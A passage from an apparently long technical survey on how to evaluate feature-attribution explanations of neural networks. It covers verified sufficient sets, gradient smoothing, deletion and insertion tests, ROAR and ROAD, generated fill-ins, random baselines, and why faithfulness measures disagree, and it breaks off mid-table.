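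This test favours the new method, because it measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises, while SHAP and LIME were built for other purposes. The results are good evidence that the heuristic search works, at least for small sets. Nobody knows the true curve R(ε) for these networks, so the test can't measure how close any method came to it.

### Sets with a guarantee

At the zero-loss end of the curve, the explanation is a sufficient set, and for some networks a computer can prove that it is one. The tool for this is a verifier, a program that takes a region of possible inputs and either proves that the model's decision is the same throughout or finds a counterexample. (In practice, it may also run out of time.) The usual algorithm drops one feature at a time:

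1. Start with all the features in the set.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove the feature for good. Otherwise keep it, and go back to step 2 until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, so a feature that was needed when more of the others were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The result is *minimal*: no feature can be removed without making it insufficient.

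A minimal set need not be the smallest. Take the selector's input with address (1,0) and all four data bits equal to 1, which has four minimal sets. If the algorithm tries to remove the address bits first, it can drop both, since every data bit is 1, and it ends with the four-bit set {d0, d1, d2, d3}. If it tries the data bits first, in order, it ends with the three-bit set {a1, a2, d2}. Both answers are correct, although only the second includes the address. Only d2 appears in all four minimal sets, and it is also the only bit that changes the output when flipped alone.

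In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) stress the same point for neural networks, where different minimal sets can justify the same output. They use the drop-one algorithm and let the free features take any value in their range. A quick calculation of each hidden unit's possible range settles some queries without an exact solver and simplifies the rest, cutting the time per explanation by up to 89%.

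Two features can each be irrelevant alone and critical together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. At the selector's input with all data bits equal to 1, for example, either a2 or d3 can vary alone without affecting the output. If both vary, the address can move to d3 when d3 is 0, which changes the output. So testing features separately and dropping all the dispensable ones together doesn't work, though it would be faster still. FAME instead calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a batch of features before freeing them.

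The results also show that minimality is a poor indicator of size. On one network that recognises traffic signs, an existing method called VeriX+ took an average of 185 seconds to find minimal sets, which averaged 338 features. FAME took 7 seconds and its sets averaged 322 features, though it had not proved them minimal. On another traffic-sign network, VeriX+ gave the smaller sets, averaging 313 features compared with 333 for FAME.

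### The same algorithm with some tolerance

The drop-one algorithm can keep more features than necessary when it is run with a small tolerance instead of a guarantee. Suppose we allow a distortion of 0.2 at the usual example input, where {d2} alone is good enough. Starting from all six features, the algorithm first tries to drop a1. With the others fixed, a random a1 makes the address pick either d2, which is 1, or d0, which is 0, so the distortion is 0.25 and a1 stays. The same happens with a2. The algorithm then drops d0, d1 and d3, keeps d2, and stops at {a1, a2, d2}.

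The result is not even minimal, because a1 can be removed once d0 is free. A second pass would reduce the set to {d2}. One pass is reliable only if adding features to a qualifying set never stops it from qualifying, and with a tolerance it can. Repeated passes don't solve the problem in general either. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite a proof that, with a tolerance, it is NP-hard to find a set with no smaller qualifying set inside it, even for decision trees. Without a tolerance, this is easy for trees.

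They also prove that a minimal set can be found in polynomial time, even for neural networks, if the probability is averaged over a fixed dataset instead of computed for one input. But this gives one list for the whole model, and for a dense model an accurate list has to be long.

### How large are the guaranteed sets?

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) speeds up the drop-one algorithm by verifying on a smaller, abstract network. The method merges hidden units that behave alike and replaces each lost detail with a range that must contain the true value, so the abstract network's outputs are also ranges. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other class, the set being tested is sufficient for the original network too.

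If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, so the algorithm tries the apparent counterexample on the original network. If the decision changes there, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at a time. In a toy example with three features, fixing only the third gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59 when all three hidden units are merged. When only two are merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These don't overlap, which proves that the third feature is enough.

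The table compares this method with the standard algorithm on three image datasets. The explanation sizes are averages taken when the time limit ran out, so many of the explanations could probably have shrunk further. The run times are averages without that limit.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
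| Time limit for the sizes | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Set size, standard | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Set size, abstract network | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Run time, standard | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Run time, abstract network | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Anchors: sets that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sets that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The last two rows are heuristics that look for nearly sufficient sets by running the model on sampled inputs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at least three quarters of its sets failed. SIS (sufficient input subsets) also failed most of the time, and on the digits it was slower than the method with a guarantee. Neither heuristic guarantees that a set has no counterexamples, and these failures show that a set can pass a sampling test and still have them. The failures don't show how common the counterexamples are.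 Bassan and colleagues don't report the sizes of the heuristic sets alongside these rates, which matters because smaller sets are more likely to fail.

The guarantee is narrower than the one for the selector. It covers changes to each free pixel of at most 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for the photographs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. So fixing the 204 pixels for a digit guarantees the decision only if the other 580 change very slightly, not if they are blacked out or replaced.

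The size of the set depends heavily on this limit. In a separate experiment on the digits, raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average size from 59 pixels to 219. The order of testing also mattered. Starting with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive gave an average of 153 pixels, while testing them in their original order gave 231. If a network withstands every change within the limit, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no pixels. A small set may therefore mean that the network is robust around this image rather than that it bases its decision on a few pixels.

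### Larger changes and larger networks

Verification becomes much harder when free pixels are allowed to change more. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) say in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that provably minimal sets have been feasible only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. They tried the standard approach on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, letting free pixels change by up to 0.25. After an average of four hours per image, the explanation still contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had not shown any of them to be necessary, and each remained only because a query had timed out.

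De Palma and colleagues propose reporting such undecided pixels separately. Their algorithm also lets the undecided pixels vary while it tests the remaining ones, which enlarges the search region and makes counterexamples easier to find. Averaged over only three images, the total was about the same, at 457 pixels, but the algorithm now found counterexamples for 207 of them, in under a third of the time. A counterexample for one of these 207 pixels may also change undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is necessary when the undecided pixels are fixed.

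Faster verifiers would help, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. It instead studies models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes only a few features as input. Even for these models, finding the smallest guaranteed set of features is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For now, a user who wants a guarantee for a large network has to accept either a small range of changes or a long list of features.

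### Smoother maps

People also simplify explanations by smoothing them. The gradient of an image classifier usually looks grainy, with high scores scattered over isolated pixels, and many methods make it look cleaner. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that the grain comes from the network itself, because ReLU networks can change sharply between neighbouring inputs and the gradient's fine detail reflects this. To test this, they trained networks with a rounded version of ReLU and varied how sharp its bend was. On four image datasets (two of them the same pictures at different sizes), a sharper bend gave grainier gradients on average.

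They measure complexity by breaking up the map into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and taking the average frequency weighted by the power at each one. They call this the expected frequency, EF:

$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega\, S_e(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{EF}(e) = \big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(e)\big|$$

Here e is the explanation, S_e is its power at frequency ω, scaled so that the total is 1, and ∇f is the plain gradient. Smoothing a map amounts to explaining a smoother stand-in for the network. The ideal measure of faithfulness would be the difference between the network's gradients and the stand-in's, but the stand-in is rarely available, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use ΔEF as a proxy. The table gives EF for each method, with ΔEF in brackets.

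| Method | ReLU network | Rounded-ReLU network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |

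Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it halves the complexity of the explanation and has the largest gap. On the vision transformer, most methods produce explanations about as complex as the gradient, so there is little reduction in complexity to weigh against any loss of faithfulness.

The trade-off in these numbers is partly built into the measure. When a method lowers EF, ΔEF is the size of the reduction, and the two add up to the plain gradient's EF (0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390 for SmoothGrad on the ReLU network). By definition, then, any gain in simplicity counts as an equal loss of faithfulness. ΔEF also ignores where the scores are in the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that shifting a map leaves its EF unchanged, but a gradient map shifted 50 pixels to the left would have a ΔEF of zero while highlighting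 the wrong part of the image. So although a large ΔEF shows that a method has changed the gradient considerably, a small ΔEF is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Faithfulness to the gradient is also a narrow goal, because the gradient misses changes in the model's behavior a short distance from the input. An average over noisy copies of the input may capture them, so someone interested in larger changes to the input could reasonably prefer the smoothed map. Smoothing does not make an explanation sparse, however. A map with one bright pixel is as sparse as possible, but it is complex by EF because its power is spread evenly over all frequencies.

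The rounded-ReLU network's plain gradient is simpler than any of the smoothed maps for the ReLU network, and it has no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy for each dataset, partly because ReLU networks learn faster, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy rounding would lose after full training. Developers who have yet to train their network could use rounded ReLU, but it can't explain a ReLU network already in use.

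## What do tests that remove or restore features show?

Macdonald and colleagues compared attribution methods by restoring an image's pixels in order of their scores and tracking how quickly the output recovered. Most tests of attribution scores work similarly. If a ranking is right, removing the top features should change the output quickly, and restoring them to an emptied input should quickly recover the original output. These tests don't require anyone to judge whether an explanation looks sensible, but they all need a rule for filling in missing features, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

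### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the versions that most researchers now use for images. The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score and record the model's probability for its predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the next few pixels in the ranking to zero, run the model again, and record the probability for the same class.
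3. Repeat until every pixel is zero, then plot the probabilities against the share of pixels removed.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. If a test takes n steps and h_k is the probability after step k, the area under its curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

A good ranking has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

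The deletion and insertion tests use different fill-ins because a fill-in can create false evidence. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may see a balloon. This happens less often with a blurred background, which has fewer sharp edges. Blurring works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can use the surroundings of a small blurred region to guess the missing detail. Petsiuk and colleagues also say that deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, and that blurring gave every method a higher insertion score. Those are odd reasons for choosing a fill-in, since the fill-in that fools a model fastest may not remove evidence most cleanly.

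For the selector's example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), suppose a ranking puts d2 first and a1 second. With zeros as the fill-in, the output drops to 0 at the first deletion, so the deletion area is 1/12. In the insertion test, the output returns to 1 once both features are back, so the area is 3/4. No ranking can do better on either test. The position of a2 doesn't affect either area, because a2 is already 0. But with random bits as the fill-in, the insertion area is 0.85 if a2 comes third and 0.69 if it comes last.

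### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, the usual measures come from a benchmark of seven datasets that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled. An explanation here is a set of words r from a text x, and m is the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text:

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

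Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the words in r are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so lower is better, despite its name. If a method gives every word a score, the benchmark computes both measures for the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results for each measure.

Sufficiency can be negative, meaning that the model is more confident when given only the selected words than when given the full text. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the words that LIME ranked highest had a sufficiency of −0.154.

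The selector shows how much these measures depend on the fill-in. The table gives the chance that the selector outputs 1 when an explanation's features are kept or removed.

| Explanation and test | Zeros | Random bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only {a1, d2} | 1 | 3/4 |
| Remove {a1, d2} | 0 | 1/4 |
| Keep only {a1, a2, d2} | 1 | 1 |
| Remove {a1, a2, d2} | 0 | 1/8 |

When zeros replace the removed features, the pair {a1, d2} gets a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 and a perfect sufficiency of 0, because keeping the pair and zeroing the rest rebuilds the original input. With random bits, the pair gives the right output only three times in four, as in the distortion calculation. The scores become 3/4 and 1/4, and the sufficiency score now reflects the missing address bit. Getting a perfect sufficiency score under one fill-in is therefore a much weaker condition than being a sufficient set.

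### When the altered input looks strange

Random bits are a fair test of the selector because every combination of bits is an ordinary input for it. But a photograph with a thousand scattered black pixels is an *off-distribution input*, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing.

This can happen even in the selector if the fill-in is the average value of each bit, ½. Suppose the address is (1,0) and all four data bits are 1. The output is then 1 whatever the address, so the address bits are dispensable. But if both address bits are replaced with ½, each hidden unit's weighted sum is exactly 0, so all four units stay off and the output falls to 0. The fill-in value causes this drop, but someone reading the result would conclude that the address was decisive.

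*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. So most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

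The problem is worse in the parts of the curves where the image is far from the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion begins at the original image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion begins at an arbitrary background far away. The late part of a deletion curve has the same weakness, but by then the probability is usually near zero and adds little to the area.

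### Retraining after removal

To solve this problem, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lack.

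The most popular methods did poorly. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) hurt the retrained networks no more than removing random pixels, and usually less. SmoothGrad did no better. Only two of its variants, one that averages the squared noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, clearly did better than random removal. The popular methods had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

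But ROAR doesn't test the model that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose the selector's data contained a copy of a1 that the network didn't use, as in the earlier example with Shapley values. Removing a1 would ruin the original network's output on many inputs, but a retrained network could use the copy instead, so a correct explanation would fail ROAR. Hooker and colleagues test many levels of removal partly to catch this, since accuracy should drop once all copies are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

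To support ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which was 75% of the features. They take this as evidence that tests without retraining are misleading. But the same noise term enters all 16 features, so the best linear model also gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" ones, which help cancel the noise in the other four. The test without retraining therefore described the original model more accurately, because that model does use those 12 features.

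ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. A compromise that takes less computation would be to fine-tune the original network briefly on images with random pixels removed, then use it to test every explanation. Images with missing pixels would be closer to its training data, and its weights would stay closer to the original's. But the explanations would still be of a slightly different model, and training on scattered missing pixels may not prepare a network for an explanation that removes a whole object, such as a dog.

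### Less revealing fill-ins

Another reason to doubt ROAR's ranking of methods is that the pattern of removed pixels may itself reveal the class. This pattern remains visible when a test paints every removed pixel the same colour. For example, if an explanation marks exactly the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise, so accuracy falls less when the outline is better.

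In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network only on maps of which pixels each explanation would remove, without the colours. For one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. The locations of the removed pixels can therefore reveal the class, which may explain how careful methods could do worse than random removal in ROAR.

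Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes removed pixels harder to detect and needs no retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Because neighbours may also be missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels at once, then adds a little noise.

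Rong and colleagues checked whether eight attribution methods ranked in the same order under different versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important pixels removed first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
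| Retraining vs none, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs none, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, one explanation method ranked last if the most important pixels were removed first, but first if the least important were. When they were replaced with averages of neighbouring pixels, the two versions of the test mostly agreed, and retraining the model hardly changed the ranking of methods. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining can be skipped. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

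This is good evidence that the fill-in caused much of the earlier confusion, but not that the resulting order is correct, because several versions of a test can share a bias. One likely bias is towards smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed attribution maps without looking at the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the maps' ROAR scores. Blurrier maps did better on three image datasets, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing a method's maps raised its ROAR result to the level of two smoother competitors.

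*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) reports ROAD scores on larger photographs. Blurring SmoothGrad's maps improved their score from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better), which moved SmoothGrad from last of eight methods to third. This is probably because ROAD can fill in scattered pixels almost perfectly from their neighbours but can't restore a missing object. Blurring may sometimes also make the ranking of pixels more accurate by averaging out noise, since important pixels are often next to each other. But a ROAD score can't distinguish that improvement from the advantage of removing pixels in compact blocks. The paper also finds that ROAD scores closely track those from simpler deletion tests, and leaves users to weigh ROAD's sounder theory against its longer running time.

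### Generated fill-ins

Image generators can fill a removed region more realistically than an average of the surrounding pixels can. If a generator replaces a dog with plausible grass, the photograph still looks ordinary, so any fall in the score for "dog" is more likely to come from the dog's absence.

However, a generator may paint the removed object back in. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) traces this partly to clues left in the picture, such as the object's shadow or an object-shaped hole. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) adds the name of the removed class to a list of things the generator should avoid. This may keep the object out, but the fill-in then depends on those instructions as well as on the generator's training.

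Like Shapley values with replacements from matching cases, a test with realistic fill-ins reflects what a feature reveals more than what the network uses. In the selector with a copy of a1, a perfect generator would restore a1's correct value from the copy, so removing a1 would never change the output.

One check is to repeat the test with a second generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out which ones affect the descriptions that people and 19 vision-language models give. Its main results use one generator, but it also rebuilds all 1,306 altered scenes with another of a very different design. The gap between people and models remained, so one generator's quirks are unlikely to explain the finding. The two generators could still share a flaw, such as replacing every removed object with bland background.

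Researchers have also used generators to supply reference inputs for integrated gradients, instead of using a black image. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tested whether the generator caused the reported gains by comparing generated references with random noise on three image datasets and two networks.

| Reference for integrated gradients | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
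|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Generated, flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Generated, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| One noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Noise did at least as well as either generator on these measures, without extra computation. Even giving each image a reference generated for a different image improved the deletion area in all 12 comparisons. The generators apparently helped only because their references looked like noise rather than being black.

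The study does not show whether generated fill-ins would improve the deletion test itself, because its tests filled removed pixels with the average colour. Kavak and Wachinger say that this avoids off-distribution problems and cite Hooker and colleagues, but Hooker and colleagues saw accuracy fall to 0.5% with this same fill-in. A noise reference might also do well in such a test partly because its average is close to the average colour, so integrated gradients and the test measure nearly the same change. Repeating the comparison with other fill-ins would show how much of the advantage remains.

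### When the test becomes the target

If the areas under the two curves measure faithfulness, one could optimise them directly to produce explanations. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) added both measures to a training objective. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a separate network, Ra-NEM, to rank the pixels of any image for a given classifier. Each round of training keeps the k top-ranked pixels, for a random k, and fills the rest with zeros, blur or random noise. It then adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for its original prediction. Averaged over all values of k, that probability is the area under the insertion curve. The hard cut between kept and removed pixels has no useful gradient, so the method adds noise to the scores and uses a smooth cut-off when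 it calculates gradients.

On 1,000 new images and four classifiers, the insertion area minus the deletion area averaged 0.494 for Ra-NEM, 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.139 below RISE even though it is trained for this measure. RISE tests thousands of masked copies of each new image, while Ra-NEM predicts its ranking in about four milliseconds without testing any.

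Even after this kind of training, a high area, measured by running the classifier on new images, shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough to restore the prediction when placed on a certain background. It is less safe to infer that the model relied on those pixels in the original image. That assumes the background contributes nothing, and an optimiser will exploit any case where it does. If an oval of pixels on black looks like a balloon, training will favour ovals in pictures of balloons.

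The selector is a harmless example. With zeros as the fill-in, an optimiser could reach the best possible areas under the curves without learning to rank a2 above the idle data bits. With random bits, the best ranking for insertion includes a2 in the top three, so how good the optimised ranking is depends on the fill-in.

Møller and colleagues use three fill-ins in training partly to guard against such effects. When they varied the fill-in at test time on one classifier, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros, 0.163 with noise and 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM trained on all three, so this doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar fill-in, such as ROAD's neighbour averages. They also report good results on other measures. For example, Ra-NEM needed to zero 17% of an image's pixels to change ResNet-50's prediction, against 24% for RISE. But this test also involves blacking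 out pixels in ranked order, so it is not much of an independent check.

It is also unclear in what order *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* removed pixels to get its published deletion scores. The original test, by Petsiuk and colleagues, removes the most important pixels first, but the paper's formula removes the least important first. Deletion then mirrors insertion, and with the same fill-in, the areas under the two curves always add up to 1. Ra-NEM's training keeps the top pixels and never removes them, so if the published scores follow the original order, they test something the network didn't train on and are the stronger part of the evidence. If they follow the formula, they are insertion scores with a different fill-in.

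A method optimised for a measure can score well on it for other reasons. Kavak and Wachinger describe DiffIG, a method whose guidance was trained on the same insertion and deletion measure used to test it. With the guidance switched off, DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score, so most of the improvement came from something else, probably averaging over many paths.

### Gains over random orderings

Scores from these tests mean little without knowing what a random ranking would get. The selector's example input has 15 possible pairs of features. With zeros as the fill-in, removing a pair changes the output if the pair contains a1 or d2, as nine of them do, so a random pair has an average comprehensiveness of 0.6. A random set of four features averages 0.93, because only one of the 15 such sets avoids both a1 and d2. A four-feature explanation that scores 0.93 is therefore no better than chance,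 whereas {a1, d2} scores 1, which is 0.4 above the average for random pairs. The random sets must be the same size as the explanation because removing more features usually changes the output more.

DeYoung and colleagues reported random rankings alongside their text results, and these change how some of the scores look. They tested the attention weights of a text model, which show how strongly it draws on each word, as a ranking on five datasets with the same type of network. Three of them show the range:

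| Dataset | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.330 | 0.233 |
| Checking claims against sources | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.583 | 0.487 | −0.096 |

The gain is the random score minus the attention score, since lower sufficiency is better. The first two raw scores are similar, but attention picked out useful words in the film reviews, while it chose words no better than chance in the claim-checking task and worse than chance on pairs of sentences. The random rows that DeYoung and colleagues included are useful because the raw scores partly reflect how easily each model's confidence falls when any words are removed. The same applies to comparisons between models. In the study of pruned vision transformers, extra training alone changed most measures of saliency maps at least as much as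 pruning did, so a lower deletion area in one model need not mean better explanations.

Image studies often leave out a comparison with random rankings. The main results in *RISE* and those for Ra-NEM don't include one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) does, and random rankings beat occlusion, which scores each region by hiding it, in three of four insertion comparisons. In the first, random rankings scored 0.233 and occlusion scored 0.154, which would have looked like a weak success without the random score.

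An average gain can also hide a lot of variation. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, explains a network that predicts grocery sales and reports the gap between attributed and random order for 30 product histories. The average gap was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, both too large to be due to chance, but the standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the attributions did worse than a random order for nearly one history in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across many products, not for each forecast. Someone who wants to know why a particular forecast was high would need to check the gap for that forecast.

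## Why do measures of faithfulness disagree, and which one suits a given use?

Different tests of faithfulness often rank different methods best, even when applied to the same explanations. In an early example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) scored four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture, on one small image classifier. One test removed the highest-scored pixels first and looked for a large fall in the output. The best method was SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Another standard test removed the lowest-scored pixels first and looked for a small fall. On this test, the gradient multiplied by the input came last, and the edge detector was among the best even though it uses no information about the network.

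This is partly because edge maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting these areas with the average colour removes little information. The treatment of negative scores also mattered, because SHAP can give pixels negative scores and the test removed the most negative pixels first, as if they were the least relevant. Tomsett and colleagues present these findings as an illustration from one network, not a general result.

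*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) found little agreement among three measures on tabular data. One of these, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), is the average absolute change in the prediction when noise disturbs the k top-ranked features. On spam email data, three versions of integrated gradients with different references each came first for some range of k. At one setting, random scores beat a real method. Barr and colleagues also took correct explanations of a simple model and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong inputs. PGI did not fall steadily as that share grew, as a good measure should.

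Measures can also disagree because of how researchers pool their results. Saifullah and colleagues found that several measures agreed fairly well on document-reading models, but a measure called infidelity correlated with none of the others, and they call it unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares infidelity with a new measure of how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the model's output. The rank correlation between the two was 0.12 across all datasets and models together, but 0.43 within a single dataset, model and data split. The correlation within a single split matters more to someone choosing an explanation method for one model.

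### Three choices behind a measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures disagree mainly because they test different claims. They write a measure of faithfulness as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here e is the explanation, ν is the rule for choosing comparison inputs, and ω is one comparison. The function ℓ records how far the model's response to that comparison counts in the explanation's favour, and 𝒜 combines the results, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of them show the range:

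| Measure | Comparison input | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input with a random perturbation | Output changes as the scores predict | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of features replaced | Output falls more when the set's total score is higher | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Output falls | One comparison |
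| PGI | Top-ranked features disturbed by noise | Output moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Top-ranked features restored to a blurred image | Output is high | Weighted average |

The formula covers only measures that run a fixed model on altered inputs, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model.

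Infidelity tests whether attribution scores predict the size of a change. If I is the perturbation subtracted from the input x, and φ is the list of scores, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The product φ·I is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means the scores predicted every tested change exactly.

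The choice of perturbations alone can reverse a ranking. At the selector's usual example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), we can compare the gradient with integrated gradients from the all-zero reference:

| Perturbation | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one bit, chosen at random | 0 | 0.25 |
| Set each bit to zero with probability ½ | 0.25 | 0.125 |

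As before, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of flipping any one bit but overstates the fall when a1 and d2 both become 0. Integrated gradients get the fall for that pair right but are wrong about each bit alone. A report that one of these methods "has lower infidelity" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which perturbations were used.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues also build a model with four on-off features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation best. The input to explain has all four features on, and the model's output for it is 20. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for {1, 2}, 7 for {2, 3}, 6 for {3, 4} and 5 for {1, 4}.

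Three explanations, P, Q and R, score the features as follows. Infidelity here is based on switching off one feature at a time, and the other two measures use each explanation's two top-ranked features.

| | Scores | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
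| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

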